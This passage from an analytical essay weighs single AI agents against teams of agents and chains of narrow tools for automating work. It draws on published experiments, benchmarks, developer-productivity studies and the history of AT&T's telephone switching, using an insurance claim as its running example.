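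Tomašev and colleagues nevertheless think that a group of agents may be easier to govern than a single powerful system, because people can regulate what passes between agents even if they can't tell what happens inside one. They propose tying each agent's identity to a legal owner, requiring agents to put down a deposit that they lose if they misbehave, and halting activity automatically when it spikes, among other measures. At Dana's insurer, the payment tool might accept requests only through a monitored gateway. Each of these measures restores some of the friction that shared standards remove. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that agents with rigorous safety checks could lose business to faster, cheaper ones without them, and suggest certificates that would let safer agents charge more.

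## Experiments on AI systems

Drexler expects a system made of parts to keep up with a single agent, while Ngo and Shah expect it to eventually fall behind at most tasks. Experiments could settle some of this disagreement. An ideal experiment for Dana's insurer would run a thousand claims through narrow tools connected by a script, through the same tools with an AI orchestrator, and through one agent that does every step. It would then add up what each arrangement cost to build, check and repair. Nobody seems to have published an experiment like this.

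Most of the published experiments compare one AI agent with a team of agents. The team usually consists of copies of one or two general language models with different instructions, such as to act as the researcher or the reviewer. These experiments are relevant to the premise that joining tools is costly, because they show what happens when AI systems pass work to each other. But they don't test narrow tools, since any of the copies could attempt the whole job alone.

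### One agent or a team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. They arranged the models in five ways:

- A *single agent* does everything and keeps the whole history in view.
- *Independent* agents work without contact, and their answers go into one document that nobody cross-checks.
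- In a *centralized* team, an orchestrator hands out the work and checks what comes back.
- In a *decentralized* team, the agents debate until they agree.
- A *hybrid* team has an orchestrator, but its members can also talk to each other.

Every arrangement had the same tools and the same total budget of computation, so a team had to share what a single agent could spend by itself. These are the average success rates for three of the arrangements:

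| Tasks | Single agent | Independent agents | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

Debating teams scored slightly higher than a single agent on web research (35%) and office tasks (66%). Overall, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent on average, with results ranging from a relative gain of 81% to a loss of 70%.

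Records of individual runs show why. To make a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone to the crafting grid and made the wall. A centralized team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although the lookup was instantaneous and all of them could already see the inventory. Their messages to each other used up computation that the job needed. In the financial tasks, a single agent worked through its sources one after another and never analyzed them in much depth. A team could assign regulatory news, company filings and the effects on operations to three agents working at the same time.

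Only some of the work on Dana's claim can be done in parallel. One agent could check her policy while another priced the floor, but the decision to pay depends on all the earlier steps.

Coordination took a lot of extra work. A single agent needed about 7 turns (rounds of thinking and responding) per task, a centralized team about 28 and a hybrid team about 44. The paper reports that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. These multiples are estimates, from the records of the runs, of how much additional work coordination failures caused. Failure rates differed much less. Independent agents failed at about 63% of the tasks, centralized teams at 54% and single agents at 53%. So an orchestrator that checked the work undid most of the harm from splitting it up, but it took about four times as many turns as a single agent.

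Teams of agents tended to help only where a single agent succeeded less than about 45% of the time. Kim and colleagues consider this their most robust finding, though it is partly to be expected, since a system that usually succeeds has little room to improve. It also fits Shah's picture of a moving frontier. The newest models in the experiments date from 2025, so single agents are probably now the better choice for some of the tasks where teams helped.

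The individual numbers are rough. Two of the six sets had only 20 tasks each, so a single result on them could be off by about 20 percentage points either way, and the researchers used the same instructions for every model instead of tuning them. Still, this is decent evidence that one agent avoids some coordination costs when each step depends on the last. But the agent beat a group of language models that had to explain themselves to each other in English. None of the five arrangements included a script that copies an amount from one tool to the next, which would avoid that problem.

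### More agents and more money

A team of agents may do better than a single agent if it can use more computation. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the research feature of its chatbot, Claude. A lead agent plans the research and typically starts three to five other agents, which search at the same time and send back summaries. A system with a large model, Claude Opus 4, leading several copies of the smaller Sonnet 4 scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal test. One task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The single agent searched company by company and failed, while the team divided up the companies and found the answers.

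The team also costs nearly four times as much as one agent, because an agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, according to Anthropic. If those ratios held in the test, and if the score measures the share of questions answered correctly, each correct answer from the team cost about twice as much as one from the single agent.

Anthropic reports that on a different test, which involved finding obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance by itself. Much of the team's advantage may therefore come from reading more pages. Dividing the work makes this possible, because one agent can process only a limited amount of text at once. But switching from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved results more than doubling the older model's tokens did, so a firm that builds an elaborate team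 may find that next year's single model does about as well.

Adding agents also has limits. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports tests in which teams of different sizes built web applications. Tokens per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents, then rose. This measures cost, not the quality of the applications, and total cost kept growing beyond eight agents, so the result helps in choosing a team's size but not in deciding whether to use a team.

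Anthropic says multi-agent systems suit jobs that are valuable and easy to split, and are a poor fit for jobs whose parts depend on each other, as in most programming. By that standard, a team of agents would suit the thousands of pages that follow a factory fire, but Dana's claim is too small, and too many of its steps depend on earlier ones.

The same account describes an agent the company built to try out faulty tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, sometimes dozens of times, and rewrite their descriptions. Agents that used the new descriptions finished their tasks in 40% less time. Writing a good description is part of the work of integrating a tool, so this result supports Drexler's expectation that AI will make joining tools cheaper. The premise that joining tools is costly therefore becomes a little weaker as AI improves.

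### Where hand-offs between agents go wrong

The day before Anthropic published its account, Walden Yan of Cognition, the company behind the programming agent Devin, advised developers against using teams of agents in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025). He imagines two agents building a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One misunderstands the request and makes scenery that looks like Super Mario. The other makes a bird that moves wrongly and matches neither game. A third agent then has to combine their work. Even with clearer instructions, the two might choose clashing styles, because every action involves small decisions that nobody wrote down. Yan recommends letting a single agent do everything in sequence, or at least showing each agent the full record of what the others did.

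The advice comes from a company that sells such an agent, and it includes no measurements, but it matches Anthropic's on most points. Anthropic's early system sometimes had the same trouble. When the lead agent asked for research on "the semiconductor shortage", one agent investigated the car industry in 2021 and two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) analyzes 1,642 recorded runs of seven multi-agent systems, which failed between 41% and 86.7% of the time, and sorts the failures into 14 types. A little over 40% came from the design of the system, for example when an agent ignored part of the task, repeated a step or didn't stop when it should have. About a third came from interactions between agents, as when one didn't pass on information that another needed. The rest came from missing or shallow checks.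 In one case the agents wrote a chess program, and the checker confirmed that the code ran but didn't test whether it followed the rules of chess.

Most of the failures weren't hand-off failures in the strict sense, since a single agent can also repeat itself or stop too early. The collection includes no single-agent runs for comparison, so it shows where teams of agents go wrong but not how much of the trouble a single agent would avoid. Clearer roles and a final check against the original goal raised the success rate of one team of programming agents by about 15 percentage points, but the team still failed more than half the time.

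Discussion can also make agents less accurate. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 failed runs in which agents discussed questions over several rounds, on subjects from medicine to finance. Many of the failures began only after the agents first read each other's answers. Sometimes the other agents persuaded the one with the right answer to abandon it, and sometimes the group kept the same misreading of the question from round to round. Because the study covers only failed runs, it can't show how often discussion corrected a wrong answer.

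Cognition later found a use for several agents. In April 2026, Yan's *Multi-Agents* reported that teams of agents work when only one makes changes and the others advise it. A second copy of the model reviews the code that Devin writes and finds an average of two bugs in each batch of changes, about 58% of them severe. This works best when the reviewer knows nothing about how the first agent reached its solution, which is surprising given Yan's earlier principle. His explanation is that models get worse as the text in front of them gets longer, and the first agent has accumulated a lot of text after hours of work. The reviewer starts with only the changes, so it also can't pick up mistaken assumptions from the instructions.

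Cognition's count suggests that a second copy of a model catches many bugs even if it shares some of the first copy's blind spots, although the company doesn't report how many bugs both copies missed. If an insurer checked Dana's claim in a similar way, a second copy that saw only the invoice, the date of her report and the proposed decision might well notice that the repair was dated before the leak.

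This supports Drexler's proposal more than the case for one undivided agent, since his open agency also separates the system that proposes from the systems that criticise. But the only system that writes in Cognition's arrangement is an agentic planner in Carlsmith's sense, and the others assist it.

### Chains of specialised models

The closest thing to a test of narrow tools is a case where developers first joined specialised models in a chain and later replaced the chain with a single model. Yan describes one from programming. In 2024 large language models were bad at editing files, so many products had a large model describe a change in words and a small model rewrite the file to match. The small model often misread descriptions that were even slightly ambiguous. By mid-2025 most products had one model decide on the edit and make it. Yan gives no error rates, but products switched because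 information was lost at the hand-off, as the argument for agents would lead one to expect.

Voice assistants also moved from several joined models to a single one. Until May 2024, ChatGPT's voice mode used three models. The first turned speech into text, the second wrote a reply and the third read it aloud. OpenAI put the average delay at 5.4 seconds with GPT-4, and the second model received only text, so it missed the speaker's tone and laughter. GPT-4o handled sound directly and answered in about a third of a second on average. These are OpenAI's own figures, and GPT-4o was also faster in other respects.

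Speech translation has the best measurements, because researchers have spent years comparing chains of separate models with single, direct models. A chain first transcribes the speech and then translates the transcript, so a misheard word ends up in the translation. A direct model goes straight from speech in one language to text in another. In 2021 Luisa Bentivogli and colleagues had professional translators correct the output of both kinds of system for English speech into German, Italian and Spanish. The two were about equally good, and people had no preference and could not reliably tell them apart. In 2025 a team at Meta reported in *Nature* that its jointly trained model, SeamlessM4T, scored up to 8% higher than the best chains for speech into text and up to 23% higher for speech into speech.

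Chains did better at first because transcripts and translated documents are plentiful, while recordings paired with translations are scarce. The single model caught up as developers gathered more data, which again looks like Shah's moving frontier. An insurer has a similar shortage. It may have millions of invoices but few complete records of what a handler saw, thought and did on each claim.

These cases support the claim that one system should cover a run of closely connected steps, but not that it should be a goal-directed agent. A speech translator doesn't plan anything, and its three or four steps always come in the same order. A firm could train one model to read the invoice, compare the dates and estimate the loss, and still use a script to control what happens to the result.

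Teams that combine different models have had mixed results. Cognition paired SWE-1.5, its own fast and cheap programming model, with Anthropic's stronger Sonnet 4.5, which SWE-1.5 could consult when it got stuck. According to Yan, this closed only a small part of the quality gap between the two, because SWE-1.5 was poor at choosing when to query Sonnet 4.5 and what to query it about. Claude and GPT models worked well together, however. They are all very capable general models, but they can still specialise, since one might be better at finding bugs and another at judging images.

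Kim and colleagues ran a small test of 13 mixed teams on web research. Centralized teams that mixed strong and weak models scored an average of 12.6 percentage points below all-strong teams, while mixed debating teams scored 2 points above. Worker quality mattered more than orchestrator quality. With Anthropic's models, a weak orchestrator with strong workers even beat an all-strong team, by 42% to 32%. If this held more widely, a firm could put a cheap planner, or possibly a script, in charge of good workers. One benchmark is weak evidence for that, especially as the other two model families did worse with such a mixture.

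### Whole projects

The experiments described so far compare designs with one another, while other tests measure how much of a job AI can do from beginning to end. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed, mostly for clients they found online. The projects include architectural drawings, animated videos, product designs, games and data analysis. Half of them took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the 240 projects were worth about $144,000 in total. The AI agent receives the original brief and files and has to deliver the finished work. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

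In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded at 2.5% of the projects. Those it succeeded at were mostly cheap, worth $1,720 altogether, or 1.2% of the total value. The agents did well at mixing audio, making logos, writing reports and programming simple charts. Elsewhere they handed in files that wouldn't open (18% of deliverables) or incomplete work (36%), including an 8-second video where the brief asked for 8 minutes. In 15% of cases the parts didn't match, as when a house looked different from one view to the next.

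A single agent made all the views in that last failure, so putting every step inside one system doesn't guarantee that the pieces fit together. Mazeika and colleagues trace many of the failures to agents that couldn't check their own work, particularly when checking meant looking at a building or playing a game.

The scores have risen quickly. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reports a success rate of 16.1% by July 2026, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 8.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that the new tests also used better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and instructions. Some of the gain may therefore come from ordinary engineering that joins a model to its tools rather than from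 better models, and the scores don't separate the two.

OpenAI's GDPval gives a model a well-defined assignment from an occupation such as law, nursing or accounting, and any files it needs. The model gets one attempt and can't ask questions. Experts then compare its work with a professional's without knowing which is which. In the first results, from autumn 2025, they rated the best model's work as good as or better than the professional's in just under half of the comparisons. By contrast, the best agent tested on freelance projects that autumn completed one in forty.

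Some of the difference probably reflects the gap between doing steps and doing whole workflows, but the type of work differs too. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and slides, which language models handle well, whereas the freelance projects contain a lot of video, sound and three-dimensional design. To measure the effect of length alone, researchers would have to split the same projects into pieces and test AI on both the pieces and the whole projects.

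The freelance score also can't show that partial coverage is worth little, because that assumption is built into the scoring. An agent that does 90% of an animation and leaves the rest to a person gets the same zero as one that delivers an empty file, though a freelancer might happily pay for the first. Mazeika and colleagues treat GDPval as a sign of how much AI could help people, and their own test as a measure of how much work it could do without them.

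Neither test includes much integration cost. The Remote Labor Index leaves out work that requires talking with the client or cooperating with a team, and Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, conclude that the tasks in both are too self-contained for high scores to mean full automation of a profession. Freelance projects are self-contained because a client can send a job to a stranger on the internet only if it fits into a written brief and a folder of files. They are therefore the kind of work that firms already find easy to hand off. Dana's claim would never appear among them, because half of the work is looking things up in the insurer's systems and phoning Dana. A perfect score would show that agents can do whole projects, but not what they could do inside an organization.

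### How long a run one agent can manage

METR, the research group whose trend Bayesian Investor extended to physical work, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. The *50% time horizon* is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. An insurer would care more about the horizon at 80% success or higher, which is much shorter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a horizon of about an hour at 50% and about 15 minutes at 80%. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, from late that year, was nearly five hours at 50% and under half an hour at 80%.

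If every minute of work carried the same small chance of a fatal mistake, the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time would be only about three times the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. A tenfold gap suggests that success depends heavily on the particular task, and that a model that can do many long tasks still fails at some short ones. An insurer therefore couldn't rely on the agent for every task under half an hour.

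The horizons have grown fast. In May 2026 METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. METR also cautions that its estimates have wide margins, which for Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to over twenty. A horizon of five hours doesn't mean that the model works for five hours or can do any job that takes a person that long. The tasks are self-contained and come mostly from software, machine learning and computer security, and a program can usually score them. The people whose times set the scale lacked the background an employee builds up over years in a job.

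Automatic scoring can also miss part of the work. In 2025 METR checked 18 programming tasks on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automated tests 38% of the time. None of its work was ready to add to the project without changes, because of missing tests, poor documentation and untidy code. These are small fixes, but somebody has to make them before the project can use the code.

The time horizons support one part of the case for agents, that a single system can cover longer and longer runs of steps. METR doesn't compare the agents with any alternative. A set of tools joined by a script might do some of the same tasks at a tenth of the price, but METR has no reason to test that.

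METR's agents also work without help, which isn't how people use them. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. How much this matters depends on how much of a person's time the interventions took, which the count doesn't measure. If a person spends ten minutes answering a question during a six-hour job, the agent still saves about 97% of the six hours. If she has to watch the job to know when to step in, the agent saves hardly any time, and she is doing much the same work as the handler who passes results from one narrow tool to the next.

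## Studies of people and firms using AI

Tests of AI systems working alone leave out the people who have to use the results. Software development is the best place to study those people, because programmers' tools record nearly every step. A developer saves code in batches called *commits*, then bundles them into a *pull request*, which asks colleagues to check the change and merge it into the shared code. The team periodically packages the code as a *release* that other people can install. Researchers can therefore measure how much of a gain in coding speed remains at each later step, up to the release.

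### Timing single tasks

Even the gain on a single task is hard to measure. METR ran a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them may therefore be unreliable.

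METR also labelled recordings of the developers' screens, with separate categories for waiting for the AI, reading its output and cleaning up its code. With AI, the developers spent less time writing code and more time prompting, waiting and checking. Dana's handler had the same problem with her tools. The trial was small, though. The developers also knew their projects unusually well, so they had less to gain from help than a newcomer would.

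METR began a larger follow-up with newer tools in August 2025. Developers who returned from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less, but both margins of error included zero. In February 2026 METR said it didn't trust these results, because many developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Those are presumably the tasks where AI helps most, so the true saving was probably larger.

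### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 opened before the target.

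To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after she started using it, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. If a developer went from 20 pull requests a month to 30 while those coworkers went from 20 to 24, her output would have risen by 50%, but they would attribute only the difference between 24 and 30, a 25% gain, to AI. The comparison group included 113 developers who never adopted the tools but faced the same target.

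By this method, AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. A developer's output rose by about 12% when she started using AI and kept growing as she used it more. The size of the gain is uncertain. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted, put the average gain after adoption at 14% and 18%, and neither is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods underestimate AI's effect because they attribute the steep company-wide rise in early 2026 to a general trend. The developers also chose how much to use AI, so those with a lot to write may have used it more.

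The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers do not appear to have met the firm's target simply by splitting each change into several small pull requests. They worked only about one more day a month. They opened 2.1 times as many pull requests for new features and 2.6 times as many for bug fixes, although nobody could tell whether the bugs were old or had been introduced by AI. Spending on Claude Code, the main tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, or roughly $19 for each pull request. These figures do not measure how useful the code was to the company's customers.

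Adopting AI also raised output more in newer code, by 44% in projects started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, where the effect could be due to chance. This fits METR's first result, which came from developers working on large, mature projects. Insurers may see smaller gains too, since their policy systems are often much older than any project at this company.

### Who reads the code

The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number (it also had more developers), while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share checked by an AI reviewer rose from about 19% to 84%. If these shares cover the same months as the growth in pull requests, the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

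People still did more reviewing in total, but most of the extra reviews were approvals without a comment. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without a comment. Pull requests the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than comparable ones by the same authors.

Checking had become the bottleneck, and the company responded mainly by automating some of it. Late in the study, it began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval, so the writing and checking of those changes became an AI chain. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed low, so quality doesn't seem to have collapsed. But that measure misses faults nobody has noticed yet and code that works but will be hard to maintain.

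Other projects show a similar strain. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular open-source projects and found no recorded review for 61% of them, though somebody may have read the code without leaving a comment. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of rounds didn't change.

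Adding an AI reviewer doesn't necessarily lighten the load on human reviewers. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers said AI review improved quality and speed, but those who used it had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of reviews. The software company StrongDM has gone further and forbids people from reviewing code, according to instructions to its AI agents quoted in the same paper.

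### From code to releases

A merged pull request is only part of a product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, through to their releases, and studied three kinds of tool. Autocomplete, from 2022, suggests the next lines as the developer types. A supervised agent, such as Claude Code, edits files and runs tests while the developer watches. An autonomous agent takes on a whole task and returns a pull request.

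The researchers matched each adopter with a similarly active developer who never visibly adopted the tool, and they took the second developer's figures from exactly one year earlier. Someone who seemed not to use AI in 2025 might have been using it privately, which was less likely in 2024. These are the average changes between 21 and 30 weeks after adoption, compared with the matched developers:

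| Measure | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Added by autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not estimated |

Adding up the rows gives the paper's headline figures of 180% more commits and 30% more releases. But the 30% includes nothing for autonomous agents, which can't publish releases themselves. A fairer comparison leaves agents out of both totals, and the gap is still very large, with about 145% more commits and 30% more releases.

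The two totals also describe different groups. The release figure covers only the 2,800 of 17,346 Claude Code users who had published a release shortly before adopting. Each percentage is an average over developers, so someone who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as someone who goes from 50 to 100. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active.

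A bigger worry is that people may try a new tool just when they are about to work harder. To test this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, while Docker, which packages software so that it runs on different computers, was followed by a rise of about 23%. Busy periods could therefore explain some of the increase in commits, but probably not most of it. The 20% rise in releases for supervised agents is less secure because it is much smaller than the rise in commits. It also varied by tool, from 29% for Claude Code to about zero for OpenAI's Codex.

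To explain the shrinking gains, the researchers apply the weak-link formula to successive stages. At each stage, people combine what comes from the stage before with their own effort, and the model holds that effort fixed. If the earlier stage produces G times as much, the next one produces

(0.75 × G⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

times as much. The 0.75 measures how strongly each stage depends on the one before it, and the power of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer for the whole economy. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Applying the formula once gives 1.54 for files, where the actual figure was 1.51. After five stages it gives 1.09 for releases, and the actual figure was 1.10.

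This close fit gives the model only limited support, because the researchers chose both numbers to match the autocomplete results. In the model, a tool that only writes code has little effect on releases. Tripling the amount of code raises releases by about 9.0%, and an unlimited amount would raise them by only about 9.5%.

### More apps, no more downloads

Next, Demirer and colleagues looked at whether people were using more software. New iPhone apps had been appearing at a rate of 30,000 to 50,000 a month, and by April 2026 the number was about 100,000. New extensions for the Chrome browser more than doubled, and Google's Android store recovered modestly after a long decline. In none of these stores did total use of the new apps in their first three months go up. (The researchers counted downloads, or ratings in the case of Apple, which doesn't publish downloads.)

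The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The researchers conclude that the extra apps aren't reaching people in meaningful numbers, and that better matches between apps and users can't explain the flat total. The second conclusion seems too strong. If the number of new apps doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 a month while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number finding at least a small audience would still rise from 8,400 to 11,200 a month. Some of those apps might suit their users better than anything available before, even if nobody spent more time on apps overall.

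The data also leave out software that firms write for their own use. If Dana's insurer used AI to build a small program that compares repair dates with claim dates, the program might save the handlers hours each week but would not appear in an app store.

### Anthropic's own code

Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. But in a September 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model), the company said it had found no sustained doubling of its research pace that it could attribute to AI.

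These statements are compatible. Suppose a researcher spends a third of her time writing code and Claude takes over 80% of that without using any of her time. Each project then takes 27% less time, so her pace rises by about 36%. To double her pace, AI would have to halve the total time each project takes, which also includes choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and working out what the results mean.

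Claude's share of the code can also rise without saving anyone work. If a developer still writes 100 lines a week and Claude adds another 400, Claude has written 80% of the code, but the value of those 400 lines depends on whether anyone needed them. Both figures come from Anthropic, which has an interest in how capable its product looks, though the finding about research pace is the less flattering of the two.

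### Explaining the gap

Checking and other human work explain at least part of the gap between activity and output. The company's records are the most direct evidence because they show both the surge in pull requests and the less thorough reviews that followed. The GitHub data show only that gains shrink at later stages, which could happen for other reasons.

Weak demand could explain the flat downloads. People have no more time for apps than they did before, so most of the new ones may go unnoticed even if they are good. Weak demand explains the releases less well, since a developer can publish a release that nobody wants. Demirer and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether the new apps are worse or just hard to find.

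Some of the extra code may also be worth very little. AI tends to write long-winded code, so counting lines overstates what developers achieved. Because code now takes less work to write, it is worth starting projects that would never have justified a week of somebody's time, and most of these will probably never find many users. An insurer would have a similar problem if an AI system wrote a ten-page report on every $200 claim.

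The number of releases has the opposite problem, because it could stay flat while the product improves quickly. A team that publishes an update on the first of every month will publish twelve a year no matter how much each one adds.

Finally, the benefits may take time to arrive. The effect of supervised agents on releases grew gradually over the 30 weeks, and the researchers had barely a year of data on apps from the agent era. At the company with the target, developers needed about nine months of use to double their output. He and colleagues compare this delay with that of the computers of the 1970s to 1990s, which raised productivity only after firms had reorganised around them.

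The cause of the delay is less clear. Developers who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks saw their gains level off for months and then jump when Anthropic released a better model, Claude Opus 4.5. This suggests that better models mattered more than practice. But the question can't be settled from the company's records, because when He and colleagues tested for the effect of new models, a made-up release date in August 2025 seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones. The answer matters to firms deciding when to adopt AI, since they can wait for the gains if better models are the main cause, but will fall behind by waiting if the cause is practice or reorganisation.

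### Teaching startups where to use AI

*Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, a research summary from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes an experiment with 515 startups that tested the value of knowing how to reorganise work around AI. All the startups received AI credits, access to leading models and technical training. A randomly chosen group also received case studies of how other companies had rebuilt their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general entrepreneurship.

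*Mapping AI into Production*, by Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning, reports that the firms with the case studies found 44% more uses for AI, mostly in product development and strategy. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to gain paying customers, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They also sought 39.5% less outside investment and didn't want more staff. This is the reverse of the pattern in software, where activity rose a lot and output rose little. The difference may be that these founders learned to look for the steps where AI would be worth the most, while a developer with an AI assistant gets better at a step she already does.

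The average revenue gain may not reflect what a typical firm gained, because the gains were largest among the top tenth of firms. For example, if 90 of the 100 startups in each of two groups earned $1,000, and the top ten earned $10,000 each in one group and about $27,000 each in the other, the second group would earn 1.9 times as much on average, though nine firms in ten would be no better off. The programme lasted only ten weeks, so the results don't show whether the advantage persists. The founders in the comparison group spent their workshop time on something other than AI, so part of the effect may come from the extra attention to AI rather than from the lesson about reorganising.

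Startups also have almost no old systems to connect. Dana's insurer could read the same case studies and still need years to combine its policy, claims and billing data. In that respect, the experiment supports Drexler's idea of bypassing old organizations more than it supports any advice for those organizations.

The systems that the successful founders built are not clear evidence in favour of agents. One startup joined classification, compliance checks and bid pricing into a single process, and went from nothing to $40,000 in revenue and four customers during the programme. Another, which serves firms that send workers out to customers, replaced the work of its dispatcher, scheduler, bookkeeper and debt collector with a sequence of AI modules. Both systems covered whole runs of steps, but at least the second seems to have been built from separate parts. Using product descriptions and job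 adverts, Kim and Koning (2026) find in *AI-Native Firms* that startups do more knowledge work without large teams mainly by building AI into what they sell, beyond adding AI tools to existing workflows.

### Assistants and agents

Autocomplete is close to a pure narrow tool, since it helps with one step and the developer decides everything else. It raised releases by about 10%, while supervised agents, which also help with later steps, raised them by about 20%. This is some evidence that covering more steps captures more of the value. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because the autocomplete figure comes from a different, more active group of developers three years earlier, and the agents used much better models.

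In Demirer and colleagues' model, a tool helps more the closer it gets to the end of the process. A tool that raised the number of finished pull requests by 50% would raise releases by about 18%, roughly twice as much as unlimited code would. A narrow tool that helped people review changes faster might achieve this, even if it didn't also write the code as an agent would.

Giving agents more of the decisions brought mixed results. Autonomous agents added 72% to pull requests, more than supervised agents did, but only 34% to commits, and just 7% among the most active developers. Somebody still has to check each pull request an agent opens, so these agents can lengthen the review queue. The data on adopters end in December 2025, and today's agents are considerably more capable, but neither the GitHub data nor the company's records can show whether they also need less checking.

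Separate tools may also be unusually easy to join in software development. A pull request already lists every changed line in a standard format, records the discussion and lets a person or a program block the change, so the company could add an AI reviewer without rebuilding the tools that wrote the code. Dana's handler has no equivalent for a claim, and her insurer would have to build one before it could add a separate checker as easily.

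## Case histories: telephone switching and hospital imaging

AT&T, the largest company in the United States for most of the 20th century, had to rebuild much of its telephone business before it could automate the single step of connecting one caller's line to another's. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a mechanical switch for this in 1889, supposedly because the local operator was married to a competitor and was diverting his calls. AT&T introduced its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919, and replaced its last local operators, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in June 1978.

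Feigenbaum and Gross used AT&T's archives to find out why this took so long. The company had money, knew the technology well and owned a factory that made telephone equipment, so the usual explanations for slow adoption don't apply.

### One task and everything attached to it

In 1910 a caller told an operator which number she wanted. The operator plugged in a wire, or passed the call to a colleague at another switchboard who rang the line. The operator also timed the call, wrote the billing ticket, and helped people who didn't know how to reach someone. A switch that only connected wires would have left nobody to do the other work.

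Even telephone numbers were designed for operators. In big cities a number consisted of the name of an exchange and four digits, such as Main 1234, and callers couldn't enter a name on a dial that had only digits. AT&T therefore printed letters next to the digits, so that a caller could dial M-A-I as 6-2-4, followed by 1234. Feigenbaum and Gross think dial service might have been impossible without this. Customers also needed new telephones, new directories and lessons in dialling, which AT&T gave through newspapers, radio, cinemas and demonstrations. Some customers were annoyed at having to place their own calls.

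AT&T had to solve several problems before it could adopt automatic switches. Its trials in the early 1900s saved no money, and the switches didn't match operators on speed and accuracy until about 1917. The company recommended them only after that, for local calls in large cities. Because it couldn't convert the whole country at once, it also needed equipment that could pass calls between dial and manual exchanges. And it needed a way to make the switches in large numbers.

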